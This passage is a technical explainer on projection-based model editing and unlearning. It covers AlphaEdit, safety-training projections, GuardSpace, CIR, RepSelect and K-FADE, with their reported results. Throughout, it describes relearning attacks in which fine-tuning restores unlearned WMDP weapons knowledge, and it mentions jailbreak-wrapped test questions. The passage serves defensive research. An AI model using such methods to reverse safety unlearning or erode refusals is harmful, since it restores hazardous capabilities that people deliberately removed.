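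The protected subspace can only grow. After five unrelated image datasets, it covered 78% of the gradient space, and once it covers the whole space, the network can't learn anything new. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) adds that such projections work poorly or fail when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. The projections also prevent any further improvement on the old tasks, whereas A-GEM allows it.

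### AlphaEdit

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a trained model, such as which city it names as the capital of France. Many methods treat the second MLP matrix W as a memory. Its input, or *key*, encodes a subject and a relation ("France", "has the capital"), and its output, or *value*, encodes the answer. The editor computes keys K₁ and desired values V₁ for the new facts and looks for an update Δ such that (W + Δ)K₁ ≈ V₁.

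MEMIT, a widely used editor, adds a penalty on ‖ΔK₀‖², where K₀ holds the keys of facts to preserve. Old and new facts then compete within one objective. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced this penalty with a projection and minimised

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²,

where K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The solution has a closed form, meaning that the editor can calculate it directly without gradient descent:

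ΔP = RK₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁.

The projection protects the original knowledge, but only a penalty protects earlier edits.

To build P, Fang and colleagues use keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and decompose K₀K₀ᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of K₀. They do not subtract the mean, so P also protects the direction of the average activation. Few eigenvalues are exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat all those below 0.01 as zero. The proof that the edit leaves preserved knowledge unchanged assumes exact zeros, and the method as they ran it meets that assumption only approximately.

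They made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, using the CounterFact dataset of deliberately false facts. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% after MEMIT. Average performance on six language-understanding tests remained stable through 3,000 edits, while the other editors' scores were approaching zero by 2,000. But the model's accuracy on questions about related, unedited subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. That was better than MEMIT's 51.6%, but still a large loss for a method designed around preservation. These questions correspond to (0.9, 0.4, 0) in the example above because they are close to the edited facts and nothing ensures that the protected subspace contains their keys.

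### Thousands of edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced these editing scores and then extended the test to 10,000 edits. The table gives the percentage of edits for which each model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.80 | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
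| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.20 | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.10 | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| GPT-J | 15.70 | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |

A coin toss between the two answers would score about 50%. GPT-J's recovery is strange, because a model that has lost 5,000 edits should not regain them after 5,000 more. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

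The decline in general ability is better supported. In the same experiments, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. Its score on a test of whether it refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) describes a Llama-3-8B model after 8,000 AlphaEdit edits on another dataset. Asked which river a ferry crosses, the model began "Carrick Roads is" and then repeated "Carr" over and over.

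One reason for the decline is that the projection restricts the direction of an update but not its size. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) tracked the norm (a measure of overall size) of the edited matrices in Llama-3-8B over up to 10,000 edits. The norm grew with every edit, reaching about twice its original value under AlphaEdit and more than ten times under MEMIT. If the norm of W has doubled, the accumulated update must be at least as large as the original W, so even a small leak per unit of update becomes serious. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that the matrices' dominant singular vectors also rotated. After 10,000 edits, their highest similarity to the originals was below 0.3, and the model's general abilities had collapsed.

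Drift makes this worse because AlphaEdit calculates P once, from the unedited model's activations, and then changes several layers in turn. Any leak in an early layer changes the inputs to later layers, so their projectors gradually come to protect activations that the model no longer produces. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) credits a follow-up method, BetaEdit, with measuring both the leak from a finite sample of keys and its build-up over successive edits.

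The choice of retain data can matter as much as the number of edits. *Moir* (2026) compared AlphaEdit projectors built from two text samples. On Qwen3, the projector built from Wikipedia text left scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a programming test, close to zero, while the other kept them near the unedited model's level. Wikipedia contains little code or worked arithmetic, which would explain the low scores, but Llama 3 and OLMo 2 stayed stable with either sample. A sample that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

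The method also does not work with every architecture. Suresh and Hariharan found that 99.8% of edits succeeded on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B. They suspect the cause is a normalisation step that Gemma applies to the MLP's output, which rescales the edit before it reaches the residual stream. This step could break the calculation of the values that the edit is supposed to produce. It would not break the null-space guarantee, since normalising an unchanged output gives an unchanged result.

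Even so, the projection clearly improves on unconstrained editing. In tests for the benchmark *UniEdit* (2025), it made editing much more robust as the number of edits grew. GRACE and SERAC, which retrieve stored edits at run time, were the most robust editors. GRACE's performance barely changed even after many edits, but its edits rarely carried over to related questions.

### Protecting abilities during safety training

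Safety training can reduce a model's other abilities, an effect called the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat it partly as interference between gradients. They calculate one gradient over all the model's parameters for each of two small reference sets, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. They then project out the component of each safety gradient that lies in the subspace spanned by these two gradients.

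For a small change Δθ in the parameters, the loss on a reference set with gradient g_i changes by about g_iᵀΔθ. This projection makes that term zero. Unlike A-GEM, the method removes the shared component even when it would have lowered the reference loss. The protection is only first-order, so it ignores the curvature of the loss, and the reference gradients change as the parameters change.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, followed by DPO. Projection raised their summary measure, the average gain over the original model, from 33.98% to 42.74%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose from 19.74% to 32.98%. These figures overstate the benefit because they average percentage changes over ten benchmarks, including SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which the original Qwen model scored only 3.33%. Ordinary safety training lowered that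 score to 0.53%, while projected training lowered it only to 3.03%, and this difference accounts for about 86% of Qwen's improvement. For Llama, the average over the other nine benchmarks was slightly lower with projection than without.

Ordinary safety training lowered Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 67.3% to 43.3%. With projection, the score fell only to 57.7%, but Llama also gained less on the WildChat safety test, rising from 15.8% to 45.8% instead of 59.4%. Projection reduced safety less for Qwen, whose WildChat score was 63.6% instead of 65.8%. Its IFEval score stayed at 64.0%, compared with 51.9% without projection.

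Two further experiments by Sun and colleagues, on Qwen with DPO, show the limits of a protected subspace. The projection preserved factual accuracy mainly when the reference data tested for it. SimpleQA stayed at 3.17% with only the truthfulness set but dropped to 1.94% with only the helpfulness set. The subspace also had to be updated during training. Recomputing it every five steps kept SimpleQA at 3.35%, but computing it once left the score at 1.50%, no better than the 1.57% from DPO without projection.

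### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

The protected behaviour can also be safety. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data often weakens its refusals, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, built a protected subspace from harmful prompts. Their method, GuardSpace, works with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes W and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W.

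GuardSpace feeds the model harmful prompts that it already refuses and records each layer's inputs X. With C = XXᵀ, it runs an SVD on WC, which gives more weight to the parts of the layer's weights W that respond strongly to those prompts. It freezes the top components and initializes two trainable matrices, B and A, from the bottom ones. It then builds a projector P onto the null space of C and runs the layer as W′ + BAP, where W′ is the frozen part. Because PX = 0 on the sampled harmful prompts, training B and A cannot change the layer's output for them.

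On Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on GSM8K, GuardSpace reduced the average harmful score to 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for AsFT, another defence. Accuracy on the maths problems was also higher, at 28.0% against 26.0%. Across three fine-tuning tasks, the harmful score averaged 2.40% with GuardSpace and 8.13% with AsFT. The guarantee does not cover harmful requests that activate directions missing from the sample. The choice of prompts still makes sense given the AlphaEdit results, in which a projector built from Wikipedia facts did not stop thousands of edits from degrading refusals.

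### Erasing concepts from image generators

An image generator turns the words of a prompt into vectors, called embeddings, and passes them through linear layers. To erase "golf ball", an editor can change a layer W so that it treats the embedding c of "golf ball" like the embedding c* of a harmless substitute such as "sphere". If P projects away from the main directions of the concepts to keep, one update that does this is

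ΔW = W(c* − c)(Pc)ᵀ / ‖Pc‖².

Multiplying the update by c gives W(c* − c), so the edited layer outputs Wc* for "golf ball". Multiplying the update by any vector in the protected subspace gives zero. Like AlphaEdit, this method needs no training.

The size of ΔW in this formula is proportional to 1/‖Pc‖, so the less of c lies outside the protected subspace, the larger the update must be. If c has length 1 and its component outside the subspace has length 0.1, both ΔW and the limit on the leak into imperfectly protected concepts are ten times as large as they would be without protection. If c lies entirely inside the protected subspace, Pc is zero and the edit is impossible.

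Real prompts are another source of leakage. The text encoder adds a vector for each word's position and mixes information between words, so the embedding of "church" in a full sentence differs from its embedding when the word appears by itself. An update that has no effect on the embedding of the single word can still slightly change its embedding in a sentence. Applying the edit to the word embeddings before these steps avoids the problem.

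### When principal components or retain data are missing

A protected subspace can come from a sparse autoencoder instead of principal components, as in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called *features*, correspond to recognisable concepts.

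Their method, SSPU, selects the features that respond most strongly to the forget set, after screening out those that respond comparably to the retain set. It turns their directions into an orthonormal basis U_reg by QR decomposition. It builds a second basis from the features that respond least to the forget set. Training pushes activations on forget text towards a random vector in this second subspace, while a separate loss keeps activations on retain text close to their original values. If δ is the change in a weight matrix, SSPU also adds the penalty

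‖(I − U_regU_regᵀ)δ‖².

SSPU discourages changes outside the target subspace, whereas the usual approach blocks changes inside a protected one. Because SSPU uses a penalty rather than a projection, it guarantees nothing about any particular input. The second basis does not provide protection either, because its features respond weakly to forget text but benign abilities do not necessarily depend on them. SSPU orthogonalises each basis separately, so the two are not necessarily orthogonal to each other.

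On a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, SSPU lowered accuracy by 3.22% more than RMU, the strongest competing method, which pushes activations on the forget data towards an unrestricted random vector. SSPU's accuracy was also 2.83% lower than RMU's when the questions were placed inside jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into answering. These gains are modest, and SSPU differs from RMU in both its random vector and its weight penalty, so these results alone do not show how much the penalty contributes.

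Sometimes the editor has no retain data. For image classifiers, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made substitutes for it in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* by altering the images to be forgotten just enough for the model to assign them to other classes. They ran an SVD on the activations of these altered images and projected the resulting directions out of the unlearning gradient. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 64.0% to 1.4%, and accuracy on the other classes rose from 83.8% to 85.5%. They credit the rise to a separate step that chooses the training labels. For language models, the unlearning methods CIR and RepSelect need no substitutes because they take the protected directions from the forget set itself.

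## How does filtering the unlearning gradient make an edit selective?

A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing the link between France and Paris, losing the meaning of "capital", or no longer predicting an answer after "is". Sondej and Yang measured how much an unlearning gradient mixes these changes. For each fact in a list, they ran one forward and one backward pass through Llama-3.2-1B to compute the weight gradient that makes the answer less likely. The gradients for the Paris and Madrid facts overlap by 84%, measured by cosine similarity.

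The gradient for the English sentence about Paris overlapped with the gradient for the same fact by 54% in German, 48% in Spanish, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. An update against the English sentence therefore affects a different fact in the same English template more than it affects the same fact in Spanish. Facts in another template, such as water containing hydrogen, overlapped by 7–10%. For a small step, the damage is proportional to the gradient overlap, but these figures don't measure the damage after a full training run.

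The outer-product form of the gradient explains why the overlap is so high. For a single token and a single weight matrix,

cos(g₁a₁ᵀ, g₂a₂ᵀ) = cos(g₁, g₂) × cos(a₁, a₂).

The overlap between two facts is the product of their activation similarity and their output-gradient similarity, so an overlap of 0.84 requires both to be at least 0.84 (for example, 0.92 × 0.91). If a filter lowered both similarities to 0.3, the overlap would drop to 0.09. An editor can therefore separate two facts by filtering either kind of vector, and the reductions multiply if it filters both.

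### Masking weights, rows and columns

A simpler method blocks harmful changes to individual weights. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed one gradient that unlearns the forget set and another that lowers the loss on the retain set. They changed a weight only if both gradients had the same sign for that weight, so every permitted change also improves the retain loss to first order. In tests on three small models, this masking accounted for most of their method's advantage over TAR, an earlier unlearning method designed to resist relearning.

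Sondej and Yang demonstrated a weakness of masking using facts about capitals. They computed the update that unlearns "The capital of France is Paris" and used the fact about Rome and Italy to decide what to mask. They then measured how strongly the masked update affected a paraphrase it should unlearn, "France's capital is Paris", and a fact it should preserve, the one about Madrid. Masking single weights gave a disruption-to-transfer ratio of 33%, meaning the update harmed the Madrid fact a third as strongly as it unlearned the paraphrase. Masking whole rows and columns reduced the ratio to 5%. This is one example in one model, but the result has a clear explanation.

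The harm that the Paris update does to the Madrid fact through the weight in row i and column j is proportional to g_i a_j for Paris times g_i a_j for Madrid. The sign of this product is hard to predict from another fact. If just one of g_i and a_j differs in sign between Rome and Madrid, a weight that looked safe for Rome is harmful for Madrid. The size is more predictable, because the same few rows and columns have large values for all three facts. Sondej and Yang saw the disruption as stripes along rows and columns, with the harmful weights in different positions inside each stripe. Removing a whole stripe from the update avoids changing the harmful weights wherever they are in it. This also saves memory, because masking a column of the update is the same as zeroing one coordinate of the activation.

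Projection improves on zeroing individual coordinates because shared content rarely lines up with a single coordinate. Suppose the shared direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction specific to the fact is (−0.8, 0.6). An activation with ten units of the first and one of the second is (5.2, 8.6). Zeroing its larger coordinate gives (5.2, 0), which still contains 3.1 units of the shared direction, and the fact-specific part changes from 1 to −4.2. Projecting out the shared direction instead leaves (−0.8, 0.6), the fact-specific part that the editor wants to act on.

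### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

In Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), Sondej and Yang apply this projection to both halves of the update. They assume that whatever recurs across many texts is irrelevant to any particular fact, so they do not need to label the shared directions by hand.

1. Run the forget set through the model and compute an unlearning loss. The preferred loss is the dot product of each MLP's current output with its original output, with negative values set to zero. Lowering this loss makes the outputs on forget text orthogonal to what they were before.
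2. For each MLP matrix, record the incoming activation and the output gradient at every token. After one pass through the forget set, compute the mean and the principal components of each collection.
3. On the next pass, subtract from every activation its component along the mean, and then its components along the top 24 principal components. Do the same to every output gradient with its own mean and top 36 components.
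4. Form the weight update from the filtered vectors and apply it. Recompute the components after each pass, since they drift as the model changes.

The editor can also train on retain data between updates. Performance is flat between about 12 and 48 components for both kinds of vector, but projecting out the mean alone works poorly. The two subtractions in step 3 are not exactly equivalent to a single projection, because the mean is not necessarily orthogonal to the principal components. The second subtraction can therefore reintroduce a little of the mean direction that the first removed.

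Sondej and Yang got the best results by computing the principal components on the forget set itself, where the dominant directions mostly represent grammar and general biology. Filtering out the dominant directions is riskier for tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the unwanted behaviour may itself recur in every example and so be among them.

### CIR on hazardous knowledge

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They wrote three short sentences for each question and unlearned these sentences from Llama-3.1-8B. In the relearning test, they fine-tuned the edited model on 80% of the facts for 100 epochs and measured its accuracy on the other 20%. The fine-tuning data exclude the test facts, so any recovery in accuracy must come from knowledge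 the edit left in the weights.

Sondej and Yang compared CIR with Gradient Difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and with Circuit Breakers, which pushes the model's internal activations on forget text away from their original directions. They stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text reached 100.1% of its initial value. Under that limit, neither baseline reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they let both run to 103%, which allowed 30 times as large an increase in loss. CIR still reduced accuracy after relearning 80 times as much as the best baseline on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. Ratios this large are possible because the baselines' reductions were close to zero.

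A search over settings on the cybersecurity questions separates the effect of the filter from that of the new loss. With edits to layers 6–12 and no retain training, accuracy after relearning was 57.2% for the Circuit Breakers loss alone, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding the CIR filter lowered accuracy to 43.7%, and then switching to the MLP loss lowered it to 37.4%. The filter accounts for about two-thirds of the total improvement.

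Sondej and Yang argue that selectivity also makes unlearning last. In 50 runs, relearning never restored accuracy beyond its level when disruption passed 0.1%, so forgetting from before that point survived. They found this threshold by trial and error. They think this happens because a disruptive edit breaks general concepts, which fine-tuning on any text from the same field repairs.

### RepSelect

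Sondej and colleagues simplified and extended this approach in RepSelect, which replaces the repeated passes of CIR with one accumulated gradient and one update.

The method begins by making the model show the unwanted behaviour. An unlearning gradient is informative only if the model produces the representations the editor wants to change, and a model that has learned to suppress the behaviour may not produce them. MUDMAN trains a copy of the model on the forget set and takes the gradient from the copy. RepSelect instead trains a LoRA adapter on the forget set for one epoch, computes the gradient of the original weights while the adapter is active, and discards the adapter.

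For each MLP matrix, the editor adds up the gradient over the whole forget set without applying it, and runs an SVD on the sum G to find its top k = 512 singular directions. The method damps these directions with a "soft collapse":

a′ = a − Σ_{i=1}^{k} (1 − σ_k/σ_i)(v_i · a)v_i.

The filter multiplies the gradient's component along v_i by σ_k/σ_i for each of the first k directions. If k = 3 and the first three singular values are 100, 10 and 1, the factors are 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The kth direction and all later ones keep their full strength, so there is no abrupt boundary between what the filter removes and what it leaves alone. Results hardly changed for k between 128 and 1,024.

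The editor applies the same formula to the output side, using the left singular vectors u_i. Because the directions come from G itself, collapsing one side multiplies each of G's top k singular values σ_i by σ_k/σ_i, which makes them all equal to σ_k. Collapsing the second side turns them into σ_k²/σ_i, which reverses their original order. For example, 100, 10 and 1 become 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The final update is therefore strongest around the 512th direction of the original gradient and weaker on either side.

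The editor subtracts the filtered gradient from the weights in a single step, scaled to stay within the disruption limit. Longer runs made the model forget more at first but left it less robust to relearning, and the best multi-epoch version was no better overall. A single step also lets the editor save the update and try it at several strengths without repeating the training.

Other ablations removed the collapse or the adapter. Without the collapse, the method could not unlearn within the disruption limit. Removing the adapter made no difference on WMDP, where the model readily outputs its knowledge, but reduced the improvement by 14–66% on three other datasets, covering facts about real people, sycophancy and animal abuse. The adapter also changes which directions the SVD finds. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 directions with and without it overlapped by only about half, whereas changing the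 adapter's rank or random seed left an overlap of around 90%.

### The recommended version as a curvature correction

Sondej and colleagues now recommend a different variant from the one in their main experiments. It takes the SVD of the retain set's gradient instead of the forget set's, and divides by the squared singular values. The rationale comes from looking for the change to a matrix that produces the most forgetting for a fixed amount of disruption.

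For a retained token with activation a and output gradient g, a small change ΔW alters the loss by about gᵀΔWa. A natural measure of disruption is the average square of this quantity over the retain set. If activations and output gradients vary independently, the average is

E[(gᵀΔWa)²] = tr(Σ_g ΔW Σ_a ΔWᵀ), with Σ_a = E[aaᵀ] and Σ_g = E[ggᵀ].

Let G be the direction in weight space that raises the forget loss fastest. The editor wants to maximise the inner product of G and ΔW while holding the disruption fixed. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives G ∝ Σ_g ΔW Σ_a, and therefore

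ΔW ∝ Σ_g⁻¹ G Σ_a⁻¹.

Each component of the gradient is divided by the retain set's variance along its input direction and along its output direction.

Suppose, for example, that G has components 10 and 3 along two input directions whose retain variances are 100 and 1. With disruption fixed at 1, the raw gradient yields 1.09 units of forgetting, projecting out the first direction yields 3.00, and dividing by the variances yields 3.16. Projection captures most of the benefit here, but division does slightly better because a small step along the first direction still adds some forgetting while causing little disruption.

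The squared singular values of the retain set's weight gradient R can be used in place of these variances because they are the eigenvalues of RᵀR, which is the sum of a_s a_tᵀ over all pairs of tokens, weighted by g_s · g_t. If the output gradients of different tokens are nearly orthogonal, the terms with s ≠ t nearly vanish, and RᵀR is approximately a weighted version of Σ_a. The same argument links RRᵀ to Σ_g. However, RᵀR and RRᵀ always have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so this shortcut gives activations and output gradients identical variance profiles even when their true profiles differ.

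In a comparison without the adapter, the recommended variant beat the squared forget-set version on the three non-WMDP datasets for all three models tested. On facts about real people in Qwen3.5-9B, the probability of the unlearned answer after relearning was 23.8% with the recommended variant and 37.5% with the squared version. On WMDP, the two variants were within 0.8 percentage points of each other.

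McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) derived the same formula independently of the projection literature in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. Their method, K-FADE, uses a second-order approximation of the KL divergence, which measures how much the edited model's predictions on retain text differ from the original's. It estimates Σ_a and Σ_g separately, so it does not assume equal profiles. They also tried a diagonal version, which corrects each weight separately and ignores how weights vary together. This version caused much more disruption for the same amount of forgetting. The result agrees with the capitals experiment, in which filtering weight by weight missed harm that runs along whole rows and columns.

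K-FADE was more selective than competing methods. It reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a chat model, on WMDP biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, about as far as RMU did. The edited model's predictions on 30,000 ordinary instructions differed from the original model's by 0.029 in KL divergence, compared with 0.053 for RMU. But 200 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all of the biology accuracy.

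This result is evidence that a selective edit does not always last. The retain data may be part of the reason, because K-FADE measured variances for the biology edit on Wikipedia text, which contains little molecular biology. The edited model's answers to ordinary instructions changed most on cell biology, virology and genetics. If the edit damaged the model's knowledge of those subjects, fine-tuning on biology papers could restore it and bring back the hazardous knowledge too. RepSelect takes its directions from text in the same field as the target, so it is more likely to spare related knowledge.

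### RepSelect's results

Sondej and colleagues ran the forget-set version on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which routes each token through a few of many small "expert" networks. The five datasets covered WMDP biology and cybersecurity, facts about ten real people, sycophantic answers, and answers that assist animal abuse. They compared RepSelect with five other methods, including Gradient Difference, RMU and NPO, which adapts DPO by treating forget examples as dispreferred answers. Every method had the same disruption limit and 30 trials to find good settings. To test relearning, they fine-tuned each edited model for ten epochs on separate examples from the same dataset and recorded the highest per-token probability that the unwanted answer reached.

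Each method's score is how far this probability falls below the original model's after the same fine-tuning. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect's score was between 4 and 40 times the best competitor's, with a median of 10 times. On biology questions in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the probability after relearning was 16.8% for the original model, 14.8% for NPO and 3.8% for RepSelect. The main scores average each method's best ten trials, but RepSelect's advantage also holds when comparing the methods' median trials.

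RepSelect's advantage over NPO is smaller when the model has to write the answer itself. Sondej and colleagues let the relearned models answer the biology questions freely and measured the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in their responses. The original model scored 28.3%, NPO 25.2% and RepSelect 16.9%. RepSelect therefore lowered the score by 11.4 percentage points, about 3.7 times NPO's reduction of 3.1 points.

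RepSelect's effect can be small even when it is many times larger than the competitor's. On animal abuse, RepSelect lowered the relearned probability by only about 13% relative to the original model. Sondej and colleagues point out that the metric is per token, so the probability of a 50-token answer falls to 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of its original value. But that calculation applies to one exact sequence of words. A model can still give the same harmful advice in other words, so harmful answers do not necessarily become a thousand times rarer.

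For animal abuse, unlearning lowered the per-token probability of harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B from 15.6% to 12.8%, but relearning then raised it to 17.8%, above the original model's starting value. RepSelect had an advantage only because the same fine-tuning raised the original model's probability even further. When the target was knowledge, though, most of the forgetting survived relearning.

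### Filtering the loss instead of the gradient

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* introduces Minor Component Unlearning, which moves the projection from the gradient to the loss. Before computing the loss, it removes the mean direction and the top K − 1 principal components from the model's internal activations. With RMU's random target cu, the loss for an activation h becomes

‖P⊥h − cu‖²,

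where P⊥ projects out the dominant directions. The derivative with respect to h is 2P⊥(h − cu), which has no component along those directions, so the loss gives the model no direct reason to change them.

The researchers combined this filter with RMU and with the MLP loss from CIR, and tested each with and without CIR's gradient filter. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out questions after relearning, with the original model's accuracy in brackets. "Years" is a set of twentieth-century events and their dates.

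| Dataset | Loss | No filter | Loss filter | Gradient filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber (57.6) | RMU | 54.6 | 53.9 | 50.5 | 43.3 |
| WMDP-Cyber | MLP loss | 55.8 | 52.0 | 37.2 | 31.6 |
| WMDP-Bio (64.0) | RMU | 49.8 | 48.7 | 47.6 | 39.5 |
| WMDP-Bio | MLP loss | 58.8 | 57.5 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Years (68.4) | RMU | 64.3 | 54.9 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| Years | MLP loss | 51.5 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 30.9 |

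The loss filter alone barely helps on WMDP. With RMU on cybersecurity questions, it lowered relearned accuracy from 54.6% to 53.9%, while the gradient filter lowered it to 50.5%. The gradient filter also did far less damage to the model's MMLU score, which fell from 65.1% to 64.1% with the gradient filter, 52.8% with plain RMU and 49.3% with the loss filter.

The difference comes from the structure of the weight update, which is a sum of products g aᵀ of output gradients g and activations a. Filtering the loss removes the dominant directions from g at the place where the loss is computed, but leaves all the dominant components in a. In earlier matrices, backpropagation through the weights in between can also mix the dominant directions back into g. CIR filters both vectors at every matrix it edits.

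Even so, adding the loss filter to the gradient filter makes the forgetting more resistant to relearning. In versions of the model that had forgotten equally well, with cybersecurity accuracy just under 24%, relearning raised accuracy to 38.9% with the gradient filter alone and to 32.6% with both filters. The benefit depends on which directions the loss filter removes. Removing the top directions lowered relearned accuracy to 31.6%, from 37.2% without any loss filter, while removing 32 random directions or 32 middle-ranking components left it about the same, at 37.6% and 36.9% respectively.

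The method is not always the best addition to CIR. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, reached 28.5% on the same cybersecurity test when the researchers combined it with the gradient filter and the MLP loss.

### Does relearning rewrite the top components?

All these methods are based on the idea that unlearning is easy to reverse because ordinary unlearning and relearning both change the dominant directions. Sondej and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology text for 50 steps and projecting the weight change onto the principal components of the activations. The top 50 components accounted for 34% of the squared norm of the change. The share was 33–41% for four ordinary unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect.

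These percentages are shares of the change within the components that the researchers analysed, roughly the top 400 of 4,096, not of the whole update. An update spread evenly over 400 components would place 12.5% in the top 50, and relearning places almost three times that share there. The concentration was stronger in Qwen3.5-9B, where the top 50 held 50–62% of the change for relearning and the ordinary methods, but only about 4% for RepSelect.

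Two updates can occupy the same directions without one undoing the other. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* measured the undoing directly. If h_o, h_u and h_r are an activation in the original, unlearned and relearned models, the recovery along component v is

(h_u − h_r) · v / (h_u − h_o) · v.

A value of 1 means that relearning restored the original value, and 0 means that it had no effect. Recovery was often above 90% for the dominant components and much lower for minor ones. The researchers derive an approximate formula for recovery, 1 − exp(−cσ²T), where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. By this formula, when a dominant component has recovered by 95%, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered by only 3%. The derivation treats the network as linear near its starting point and assumes that the relearning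 text has the same dominant directions as the forget set.

Filtering both sides helps for the same reason. In a weight matrix, the speed of recovery depends on the product of the variances on the input and output sides. If each side has one direction with variance 100 and one with variance 1, the four combinations have products of 10,000, 100, 100 and 1. Removing the top direction on one side leaves the combinations with products of 100 and 1, while removing it on both sides leaves only the one with a product of 1, which recovers slowest.

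### Testing the bound on relearning

Sondej and colleagues also give a formal result. Suppose an edit has no component along the top k right singular vectors of the forget gradient G, and suppose relearning changes the weights by exactly cG for some number c. The share of the relearning update that lies outside the top k directions, where it could reverse the edit, is then

ε_k = Σ_{i>k} σ_i² / Σ_i σ_i².

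With singular values 10, 3 and 1 and k = 1, this share is 10/110, or 9%. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on the relearning update being proportional to G. That holds for a single plain gradient step on matching data, taken from the model at which G was computed. Real relearning takes many steps and starts from the edited model, which has different errors and gradients.

If the relearning update were proportional to G, and the output gradients of different tokens were unrelated, the update would be spread across the components in proportion to the variance of the activations on forget text. In published measurements of the analysed layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 30 components hold 44% of the variance within the top 400. The top 50 held only 34% of the measured update, so relearning was less concentrated than these assumptions imply. The top 400 components hold only 65% of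 the total variance, so by this rough estimate about a third of the relearning update would fall outside them, which is too much for the bound to offer strong protection.

A corollary about LoRA is less well supported. It assumes that an adapter of rank r aligns with the top directions, so the adapter should never alter the edit when k is at least r. In measurements on Llama-3.2-3B, only 13–16% of a LoRA adapter's analysed change was in the top 50 components, close to the 12.5% expected from an even spread. The adapters had a default rank of 8, so the corollary would predict 100%.

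The bound also limits only the proportion of the update that reaches the edit, not the amount. Doubling c doubles that amount, so longer fine-tuning can still gradually undo the edit. Relearning can also restore an answer without reversing the edit, by using directions that the edit did not affect. Sondej and Yang cite earlier work in which models relearned a deleted concept using neurons with similar meanings.

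The evidence for RepSelect's robustness is therefore mainly experimental. Sondej and colleagues tested relearning confined to the low-variance directions where the edit lies. On biology questions in Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the answer probability from 2.0% to 2.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 3.8%. Knowing where the edit lay did not make it easier to reverse in this test.

Other selective methods have so far slowed relearning without stopping it. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compared several methods from the same starting point of about 40% accuracy on WMDP. Models edited with LOCUS, the selective method it proposes, generally recovered more slowly than the others but still regained much of their accuracy with enough fine-tuning. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained the model to represent forget and retain text more differently, which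 slowed but did not prevent recovery during 64 steps of fine-tuning on 40 forgotten examples.

The outcome of a relearning test also depends on the text used for fine-tuning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that closeness in topic to the forgotten material is not the main factor in how much comes back, and points to similar sentence structure instead. Earlier comparisons had led researchers to think topic largely determined the result, but they trained for a fixed number of epochs, which gave larger text collections more updates. The capitals example fits this finding, since facts that share a template also share most of their gradient. RepSelect's main test on WMDP is demanding because the relearning sentences have the same short declarative form as the forgotten ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary biology web text, which matches the topic but not the form, raised RepSelect's answer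 probability only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

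## Should the edit use the largest or the smallest singular directions?

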